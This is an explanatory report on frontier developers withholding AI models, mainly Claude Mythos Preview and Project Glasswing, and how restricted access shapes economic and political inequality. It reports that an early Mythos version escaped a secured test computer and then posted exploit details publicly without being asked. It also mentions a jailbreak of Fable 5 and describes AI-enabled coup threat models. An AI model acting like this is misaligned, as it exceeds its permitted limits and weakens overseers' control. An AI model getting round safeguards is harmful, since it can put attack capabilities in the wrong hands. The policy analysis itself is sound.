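# Withholding Frontier AI Models for Safety: Effects on Political and Economic Inequality

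## What it means to withhold a model, and how that could affect inequality

An AI developer withholds a model when it has trained the model but does not let everyone use it. Since April 2026, American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have withheld several frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. In some cases the US government asked or ordered them to. The companies cite safety. Critics worry that the few who can use these powerful models will become richer and more powerful than everyone else.

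Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. This capability is dual-use because defenders can fix the flaws it finds and attackers can use them to break in. Now suppose the developer gives the model only to a large bank. Something close to this happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* lists JP Morgan Chase among the partners with privileged access for defensive work.

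The bank's security staff use the model to find flaws in the bank's systems, then repair them. A hospital runs much of the same commercial software. If the bank reports a flaw to the software's maker, the hospital gets a patch some weeks later without any effort of its own. If the weakness lies in how the hospital set up its own network, nobody finds it. A small firm that competes with the bank in selling payment software has a disadvantage that no patch will fix, because the bank's programmers now have a better tool than the firm's do.

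If the developer had released the model to everyone, the small firm would have the same access as the bank. The hospital could also use the model, if it had anyone to run it, but so could a gang that wants to lock up the hospital's patient records for ransom. Withholding the model can therefore make the hospital safer and the small firm poorer.

### Who can use a model, and who decides

The most open form of release is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify. Under general release, the model stays on the developer's servers, and anyone who accepts the terms and pays can use it. General release with safeguards adds refusal training, filters and monitoring to stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. Under vetted access, which companies often call "trusted access", only users whom the developer or a government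 has approved can use the model. Only the developer's own staff and systems can use an internal-only model. The internal–public gap is how far the best model a developer uses itself is ahead of the best it sells to everyone, measured in capability or in months. People already disagree about this gap, and in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) calls for legislation to close it.

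A model's release level does not fully determine who can use it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts release into six levels and gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image model that its maker first offered only as a hosted service. The weights leaked twelve days later. She also points out that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to run a large model, so most people may be unable to use one even if they can download it for free.

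A model can end up at one of the narrower degrees of access in three ways. The developer can decline to sell it. A government can intervene. Alberto, in *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, quotes OpenAI's statement that, at the government's request, it began with a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models for a small group of trusted partners. Or the developer may lack the computing power to serve everyone and ration access by price, queue or quota. Such rationing has nothing to do with danger, but customers who can't get access will have trouble telling it apart from withholding for safety.

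Companies can also have a financial motive to withhold a model. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from July 2026, argues that a company with a narrow lead may do best to keep its strongest model to itself and build products that its customers cannot match. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disavowed the idea that same week, calling concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". Even so, the motive exists, and a company acting on it would have good reason to talk about safety. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, from June 2026, Asawa and Gonzalez put this difficulty at the centre of the dispute, because the companies that see the dangers most clearly also stand to gain from rules that limit competition. Asawa and Gonzalez object that outsiders have no good way to check the companies' motives, though they don't accuse anyone of bad faith.

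### What withholding protects against

"Safety" here covers at least three risks, and withholding a model does not reduce them all equally. The first is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do serious harm. The second is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The third is theft, in which someone copies the weights and runs the model without its safeguards.

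Narrowing access to a model reduces misuse more than it reduces other risks. A user who has the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything, and the developer cannot take the weights back. On a hosted service, the developer can monitor for abuse and cut users off. Vetting goes further by keeping out anyone the developer hasn't approved, although it does little to stop a dishonest employee at an approved company. If the model is only used internally, the remaining risk of misuse comes from the developer's own staff.

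Withholding a misaligned model doesn't stop it from acting on its wrong aims inside the company that built it, where it may have access to code and computing power that no customer would give it. Having fewer users limits the places where the model can do damage, but it also leaves fewer outsiders who might notice something odd.

If a model's weights are openly released, no one needs to steal them. Otherwise, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and a thief has to break into those servers no matter how many customers the service has. Giving customers access does create another risk, because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers. Keeping the model internal removes that risk. But scarcity also increases the reward for stealing the weights, so withholding a model could make attempts more likely.

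### Three channels from access to inequality

The first way withholding a model could affect inequality is through earnings and market position. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), an economics working paper, models a company that sells access to AI and also competes with its own customers. The company's gain from shutting rivals out depends on two quantities. The tier gap is the capability of the withheld model minus that of the public one, divided by the capability of the withheld model. If the withheld model scores 80 on a test and the public one scores 60, the tier gap is 20/80, or 0.25. Partner exclusivity is the share of paying customers who cannot get the stronger model, for example 0.95. The gain rises with each quantity as long as the other is above zero. It lasts as long as the company withholds the model, and ordinary competition among public models does not erode it.

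That result describes incentives and doesn't measure anyone's profits. Besanson also assumes a single dominant provider, which seems to me the most worrying assumption, because the advantage ends as soon as a rival releases an equally good model. He accepts that a closed release can leave society better off if the withheld capability is dangerous to third parties.

A lead can also widen over time if growth keeps accelerating. If two companies follow the same growth curve a year apart and output doubles every year, the leader always has twice as much as the follower. But if output grows from 1 to 2 to 6 to 24 in successive years, the leader has twice as much, then three times, then four. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this argument for countries as well as companies, and adds that a leader could use a temporary advantage to buy up scarce resources, such as semiconductor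 materials, before others recognize their value. The argument depends mostly on accelerating growth, and the most likely source of that is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

The second channel is political power. Older coups needed many human conspirators, any of whom could refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names three risk factors for a seizure of power: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to the capabilities a coup would need. Withholding a model directly affects exclusive access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next system and slowly turn it to their own ends. Both works describe hypothetical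 events, which are much closer to the case of a model kept for internal use than to that of a bank using a monitored tool to check its software.

AI companies could also gain political power without a coup. If only the companies understand the best models, legislators have to ask them what the rules should be. Asawa and Gonzalez think policymakers are already in roughly this position.

Political stability here means that power changes hands lawfully and no small group can take or keep it against the will of everyone else. A country with a government that nobody can remove can be calm, but it is not stable in this sense. Power concentration, where a small group gains economic, political or military power that others can no longer check, threatens stability. A wave of attacks on power grids using a model that anyone can download would also threaten it.

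The third channel is protection against attack. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for "differential access", giving defenders AI with strong cyber skills before attackers get it. In its example of a potentially high-risk system, software suppliers and critical infrastructure get controlled access while small businesses and the general public do not. The reasoning is that one repair at a supplier protects everyone downstream. Attackers breached 18,000 organisations by slipping malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds, and a defence at the same point would have protected all of them.

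Yet the same work lists five cyber incidents that affected critical infrastructure, and in three of them the attackers exploited no major software flaw. They entered Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel network, through a remote login that did not require a second identity check. A supplier's patch cannot fix that kind of weakness, so someone has to check the hospital's own network, although a weaker model on general release may be good enough for the job.

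These channels reach different pairs of winners and losers, and a single policy can narrow one gap while it widens another:

- Between people, the effects mostly arrive indirectly, through wages, share prices and whose medical records end up with criminals.
- Between firms, access itself is the advantage, as with the bank and the payment company.
- Between citizens and the state, a model reserved for one country's security services would leave all its firms on level terms and still shift power towards the government.
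- Between countries, nationality can decide. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* describes a reported US order that Anthropic cut off non-US citizens from two of its models, and asks whether such curbs serve security or trade.

Some of the inequality would exist even if developers released their models, because researchers would still need money for other resources. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes gaps between rich and poor countries and between elite and less well-funded universities, and attributes them to the cost of computing, data, instruments and staff as well as to the models.

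### From GPT-2 to the "haves" and "have-nots"

The practice began on a small scale in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and held back the larger versions for fear of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of the release. The company released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime, four research partners studied misuse, bias and detection, and those who received the model signed non-commercial agreements.

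OpenAI monitored public forums and found talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no direct misuse. It could not see what states or skilled criminals were doing. Meanwhile, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could, so keeping the original secret no longer did much to limit access.

Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose early users instead of the developer. One reason was that a partner who depends on the developer for access might hesitate to publish unflattering results.

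OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 openly, but it kept the weights of its successor, GPT-3, private and let approved users reach the model through web and programming interfaces. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement and developed a theory of it. Structured access lets people use a model as a tool without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. Shevlane compares it to a laboratory that prints DNA to order and screens the orders. He argues that withholding pieces of information works badly because a user who knows enough to do good with a model also knows enough to do harm.

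He also answers the objection that this gives developers too much power. Open distribution lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and people who already have money and legal authority may profit most. Selling handcuffs in every shop, for example, would not give more people the power to arrest. He proposes putting access decisions under rules set by governments or independent bodies. This is a strong answer to the concern about democratic control, but it does less for the small payment firm, which wants the tool more than a vote on the terms.

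Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made the opposite case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which attacked proposals to license the most powerful models. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, so safety rules end up limiting the public to a narrow service while a few companies keep the full model. Those companies then use it to build better models, which widens the gap, and everyone else who craves power tries to buy, bribe or steal access. In his view, the result is a society of "haves" and "have-nots" in which ordinary people are also less able to defend themselves. He would regulate dangerous uses of models rather than their development.

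Howard counts even a paying ChatGPT user as a have-not, because OpenAI keeps the weights. He also writes "We have time", relying on a forecast that gave transformative AI a less than 1% chance of arriving by 2043. That reassurance looks less convincing now. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* reports that a July 2026 letter organised by employees of frontier companies, with more than 1,300 signatures, warned that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research. If the signatories are right, Howard's case for patience is weaker, but his fear that a lead in AI would reinforce itself is better founded. It is still unclear whether many defenders with a powerful model can outpace a few attackers who have it too. Howard assumes they can, though a hospital with an old network has reason to doubt it.

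### Comparing each restriction with release

The effects of a restriction can be judged only by comparison with what would have happened without it. For most commercial models, the realistic alternative is general release with safeguards, not a free download. Assessing each case therefore means asking what harm the restriction avoided compared with release, who gained and who lost from it, how long the advantage lasted, and whether wider access could have been just as safe.

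The restriction may end when the developer releases the model, but the advantage can end sooner if a rival or an open-weight model catches up. Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, argues that whether controlled access survives will depend on the arrival of comparable models and on how strictly governments and companies police that access. The advantage can also outlast the restriction if the bank has meanwhile won customers who find it costly to leave.

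*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system becomes more capable and potentially harmful. Under this rule, systems that pose little risk should not be locked down. But the most useful models would be available to the fewest people, so it matters a good deal whether a developer has looked for a safe way to give more people access.

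These questions can be applied to GPT-2 because its outcome is known. Withholding it appears to have prevented little harm, as far as anyone could observe. The benefit went to a handful of researchers, who had it for nine months at most and could not sell anything they made with the model. Wider access would probably have been just as safe, since there was no visible damage after the Brown students published their copy. OpenAI could not have known that in February 2019. A developer that withholds a far stronger model today faces the same uncertainty, but both the possible harm from release and the possible advantage to those with access are greater.

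## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given to selected companies

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the announcement, dates the first internal use to 24 February. The model had looked so capable during training that Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems, a check it had not run on earlier models. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that, before the announcement, a misconfigured website exposed a draft blog post warning that a coming wave of models would outpace defenders.

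On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The same day, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced a programme in which selected organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Many of them had already been using it for several weeks.

A footnote in the system card says that Anthropic chose this restriction even though its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require it. In the card, Anthropic also judges that the risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even under general release. The main argument for withholding the model is therefore its skill at hacking.

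The public got a model of the same class nine weeks after the announcement. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, dates the release to Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's system card (2026) describes two versions of the model. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 went first to selected partners through Glasswing, according to *Behold Mythos!*. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that a US directive then forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 worldwide.

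### How dangerous the model was

To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a flaw in the software and then build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the machine do something it shouldn't. There is much better evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits than in finding flaws.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could build exploits for Firefox 147, an old version of the browser with flaws that Mozilla had since fixed. The researchers gave the model five tries at each of 50 groups of known crashes, or 250 tries in all. To succeed, it had to turn a crash into full control of the program and copy out a secret. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had produced two in several hundred attempts at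 the same kind of task.

Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two Firefox flaws, although the model still beat its predecessors when the researchers removed those two. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a hijacked web page, so a working exploit in this test would not have been enough to take over someone's laptop. In separate work, however, the model chained four flaws to break out of a browser's sandbox.

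A model's hacking skill poses a greater risk of misuse if non-experts can use it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers name the model's ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons for choosing Glasswing over a general release.

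The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

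The simulated network was an easy target in some ways, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, and that its performance against well-defended ones was unknown. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment.

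However, those results came from an early version of the model. A newer version tested by AISI finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI says Glasswing partners received this newer version, so the earlier results understate the capabilities they had.

Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend.

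The evidence is less clear on finding flaws, though the model did find some remarkable ones. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, it found a 27-year-old mistake that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed container, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and repeated this with different files. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

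But an older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much money looking, a possibility Epoch AI takes seriously. Serious flaws reported across 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, while Anthropic was paying for extensive searches. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library that AI tools had already checked several times. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

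Anthropic also found dangers that withholding the model from the public did not prevent, because they arose during its own testing and use. Researchers told an early version to escape from a secured test computer, and it did. It then posted details of its exploit on several public websites without being asked. The system card reports a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. In it, Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky those versions were when it first let staff use them.

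### Who got access, and on what terms

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to RTTNews, the initial group of about 50 included some US government agencies.

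On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants, based in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company said that a successful attack on any participant's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new participants, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how well they fit that description.

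By that criterion, a single hospital or town council will almost never qualify, because an attack on it harms too few people. Most small software firms won't qualify either. Their best hope is that a supplier they depend on gets access. Anthropic concedes that power, water and healthcare were among the industries that "weren't well represented" in the initial group, so even this indirect protection was uneven for the first eight weeks. About 200 organisations had access after the expansion, but Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools.

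Cost was a smaller obstacle to using Mythos Preview than getting Anthropic's permission. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if the first 50 or so partners had shared it equally. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they put into the model and $125 for every million it produced. *Behold Mythos!* gives Fable 5's prices as $10 and $50. A security team that put in 10 million tokens of code and got a million back would pay $375 for Mythos Preview and $150 for Fable 5. A regional hospital group could probably have found $20,000 for a search like the one on OpenBSD, but it would still have needed Anthropic to give it access.

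Anthropic also offered some help to those outside the programme. It gave its business customers Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest repairs. They used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers could apply for access to Mythos Preview through a separate scheme, and qualifying customers could request the instructions and software that partners had built around the model.

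### Whether the repairs reached everyone else

The argument for choosing a few large partners is the same as the argument for differential access, that repairing shared software also protects people who never use the model. This is the best answer to the criticism that Glasswing helps only the powerful.

Firefox is the clearest example. According to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Most people's browsers update automatically, so someone using Firefox at a public library could benefit from the fixes without knowing about them.

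Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered serious. Most partners had each found hundreds. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. But the report doesn't include a total for how many of the flaws found by partners had been repaired, and it omits most details because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

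More evidence is available for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Volunteers maintain much of this code, and companies and governments everywhere depend on it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results, and Openwall (2026), a security site, copied the disclosure and repair figures for 22 May. The later figures include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Repaired | Share of reported flaws repaired |
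|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired doubled in five months, but the number they knew about and had not repaired tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,450. Finding flaws had become easy, while checking and repairing them still took people's time, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

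Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can only include flaws that already have patches. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 75 had patches. Some of the other 455 were only a few weeks old, and the usual window before publication is 90 days.

A patch protects users only once they install it. Anthropic warns that its count covers fixes that maintainers have released, which users may not have installed. This matters for inequality because a large bank can install an update within days, while a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff may take months. Publishing a patch can make the delay more dangerous, because attackers can study the change to work out what was wrong. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into exploits, and other companies'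 models may soon do the same. The organisations slowest to update would then face more danger for a while after a patch is released.

An outside audit by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, gives further reason for caution. About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws, while the detailed ledger behind it showed 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. By contrast, contractors hired by Anthropic had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 early reports.

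Even by the lower figures, maintainers have fixed hundreds of real flaws in software that anyone can use. The dashboard's public records include a serious flaw in DHIS2, which health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage their data. These ministries did not need an invitation to Glasswing for someone to check their software. Outsiders have therefore benefited, but during the nine weeks before Fable 5 they benefited less, and more slowly, than the headline numbers suggest.

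### What the partners gained

The partners received a general-purpose model, which Anthropic describes as substantially better than its earlier models at software engineering, reasoning and office work as well as hacking. If JPMorganChase's programmers could use it for all their work, a small payment company without access would have good reason to complain.

Anthropic's terms limited partners to cybersecurity, which weakens the complaint but does not remove it. The monitoring described in the system card is designed to detect work that could help an attack, such as writing a computer worm, not a bank using the model to build a better payments app. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are cybersecurity businesses, so a smaller rival would be at a disadvantage even if both companies followed the terms exactly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn money from the programme because partners can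 reach the model through the three companies' cloud services.

Some gains from security work also stay with the partner. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email. Customers of other institutions did not benefit, because there was no software flaw whose repair would have protected them too.

Partners also had the advantage of learning about flaws early. They could scan open-source code as well as their own, and it is customary to wait up to 90 days before publishing a flaw. A company that found a weakness in a shared library could protect its own copy at once, while others waited for the maintainer to fix it. Doing so would usually be sensible, and Anthropic's reports contain no sign that a partner exploited what it knew about anyone else.

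Anthropic knows the most about the unrepaired flaws. By 2 November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the open-source findings they reviewed, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 findings to maintainers after this review. It had sent another 3,225 without it. A company that holds a growing list of unrepaired flaws in the world's software has a kind of power that few governments have, and the list is an attractive target for theft.

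Besanson's "tier gap" is the withheld model's advantage over the public one as a fraction of the withheld model's score, and it varies widely by test. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, so the gap is 0.16/0.83, or about 0.19. The gap is 6/22, or about 0.27, on AISI's first network test and close to 1 for Firefox exploits. None of these figures shows the size of the commercial lead, because they don't measure how much faster a partner could build and sell a product.

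The closest thing to such a measurement is a survey of Anthropic's technical employees, who estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI. But firms outside Glasswing could buy Opus 4.6, and the survey didn't compare the two models. People also aren't very good at judging their own productivity, and Anthropic estimated that the effect on its overall research progress was less than a doubling, because research also needs computing power.

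Anthropic's reports on Glasswing count the flaws found and repaired, but they don't compare partners' sales, hiring or product launches with those of companies left out. The commercial lead is therefore inferred from the model's ability and the terms of access. That inference is reasonable for security companies but much weaker for a bank or a phone maker, at least if they kept to the terms. For general work, exclusive access lasted only about nine weeks after the announcement, plus the few weeks some partners had before it. A small firm could have lost a contract in that time, but it is unlikely to have lost its market.

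### Real danger and good publicity

Some critics think the restriction was largely a sales pitch. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how good it is. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and says it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He also objects that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details, so outsiders had to take its word. The timing gives the suspicion some support. RTTNews notes that the June expansion followed Anthropic's confidential filing for a stock market listing, after a funding round that valued the company at close to $1 trillion.

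When they announced the model, Carlini and colleagues explained that they had withheld details because more than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, and describing them would have been irresponsible. They published a cryptographic hash for some of the flaws instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing about the contents, but it will no longer match if anyone alters the document. Once a flaw is safe to discuss, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that Anthropic had found the flaw when it said so. The hashes don't show outsiders how serious the remaining flaws are, but they make it harder to invent flaws afterwards.

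Quartz (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that two partners, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, credited Mythos with finding more flaws than their usual methods could have found. Both had received privileged access, though. AISI's results and Epoch AI's index are better evidence because neither depends on a partner's goodwill, and both point to a large advance in carrying out attacks.

Schneier has a stronger case about finding flaws, where curl's experience supports him and Epoch AI remains undecided. But Anthropic withheld the model mainly because it could turn flaws into working attacks, and the independent evidence supports that claim. The publicity may well have been very valuable to Anthropic even if the warning was true.

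### What a general release in April would have changed

If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April with its existing safeguards, criminals could have started looking for the same flaws as defenders that day. Fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had already found had patches. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to eventually favour defenders, as earlier automated testing tools did, but think attackers could have the advantage at first. Epoch AI also thinks wide availability would have forced everyone to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

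The harm that Anthropic avoided was plausible and possibly large, although nobody can quantify it. Sceptics reply that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 and no catastrophe followed. The comparison deserves some weight, since GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early Mythos Preview. But the version that partners received was better at building exploits, and a few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

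Releasing the model with hacking blocked would have been less drastic, and Fable 5 was roughly that. It let the small payment company use a model of this class for ordinary programming while keeping the dangerous skills from strangers. Anthropic said it didn't do this in April because the safeguards weren't ready and it wanted to try new ones on a less dangerous Opus model first. On 2 June it still wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. It released Fable 5 one week later. The release is compatible with that statement, because blocking nearly all advanced security work is easier than telling a defender from an attacker, but the timing does suggest that some of the nine-week wait for general use might have been avoidable.

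The patches did little to end that wait. Less than three weeks before Fable 5 came out, maintainers had fixed only 97 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. If general release had depended on fixing the world's software first, the public would still not have access in November.

Anthropic could also have given vetted access to more organisations sooner. Suppliers to hospitals and water companies could have had the model in April instead of June, under the same monitoring and terms. Each extra organisation would have meant more checks for Anthropic and more employees who might misuse the model or let someone steal their login. But the risk of adding a maker of hospital software is hard to distinguish from the risk of including any other company of its size, and the people it protects are among the least able to protect themselves. Anthropic widened access further on 6 October, when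 it opened three levels of cyber access that security teams can apply for and began moving Glasswing's members into one of them.

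## When the US government decides who may use a model

In April 2026, Anthropic itself decided who could use Mythos Preview. In June, the US government began to take part in such decisions. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to bar foreigners from using two new models, and later that month the White House asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers first. The public went without Anthropic's model for about 18 days and waited 13 days for OpenAI's.

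Both interventions followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order's main idea is a voluntary scheme in which developers show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and help officials choose "trusted partners" for early access (S&P Global, 2026). Federal agencies had not finished designing the scheme when the two cases came up, so officials improvised.

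### The order that switched off Fable 5

Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, had been on general release for three days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat it would not describe. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written order came at 5:21 p.m. and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

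Although the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, the company switched off both models for everyone to avoid breaking it. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A hospital's account, for example, doesn't show whether the person typing is a Canadian on a temporary visa. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that violating the order would have brought financial and civil penalties.

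The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that researchers at Amazon had found for Fable 5. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much the jailbreak let a user do.

In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

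Anthropic says the technique got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model the company tried could write the exploit code, even its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the suspension prevented very little, because an attacker could have got the same help from a model that was still available.

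Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global's account of the hearing does not include any findings from that evaluation. Anthropic named the models it had compared, so its evidence is more specific, but it also has a strong motive to play down the problem.

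One official gave Axios a different reason, saying the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which could take a few weeks. That would be a good reason to delay a model with new hacking skills, but not to withdraw one that adds little to what GPT-5.5 already offers, so the case for the order still depends on the disputed jailbreak.

The suspension put most customers on equal terms. The small payment company lost Fable 5 and the large bank lost Mythos 5, but both could still buy older models. Inequality between them returned when the government started choosing who could regain access.

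### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. The department can do this through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that takes effect without public consultation. It has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security. Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

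Commerce cited two legal provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce cited the first, because the order applied to foreigners from all countries and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

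The harder legal problem is whether someone who uses a model receives an export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the person's home country. But the rule applies only when the company releases the technology itself, and a Fable user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that falls outside these rules.

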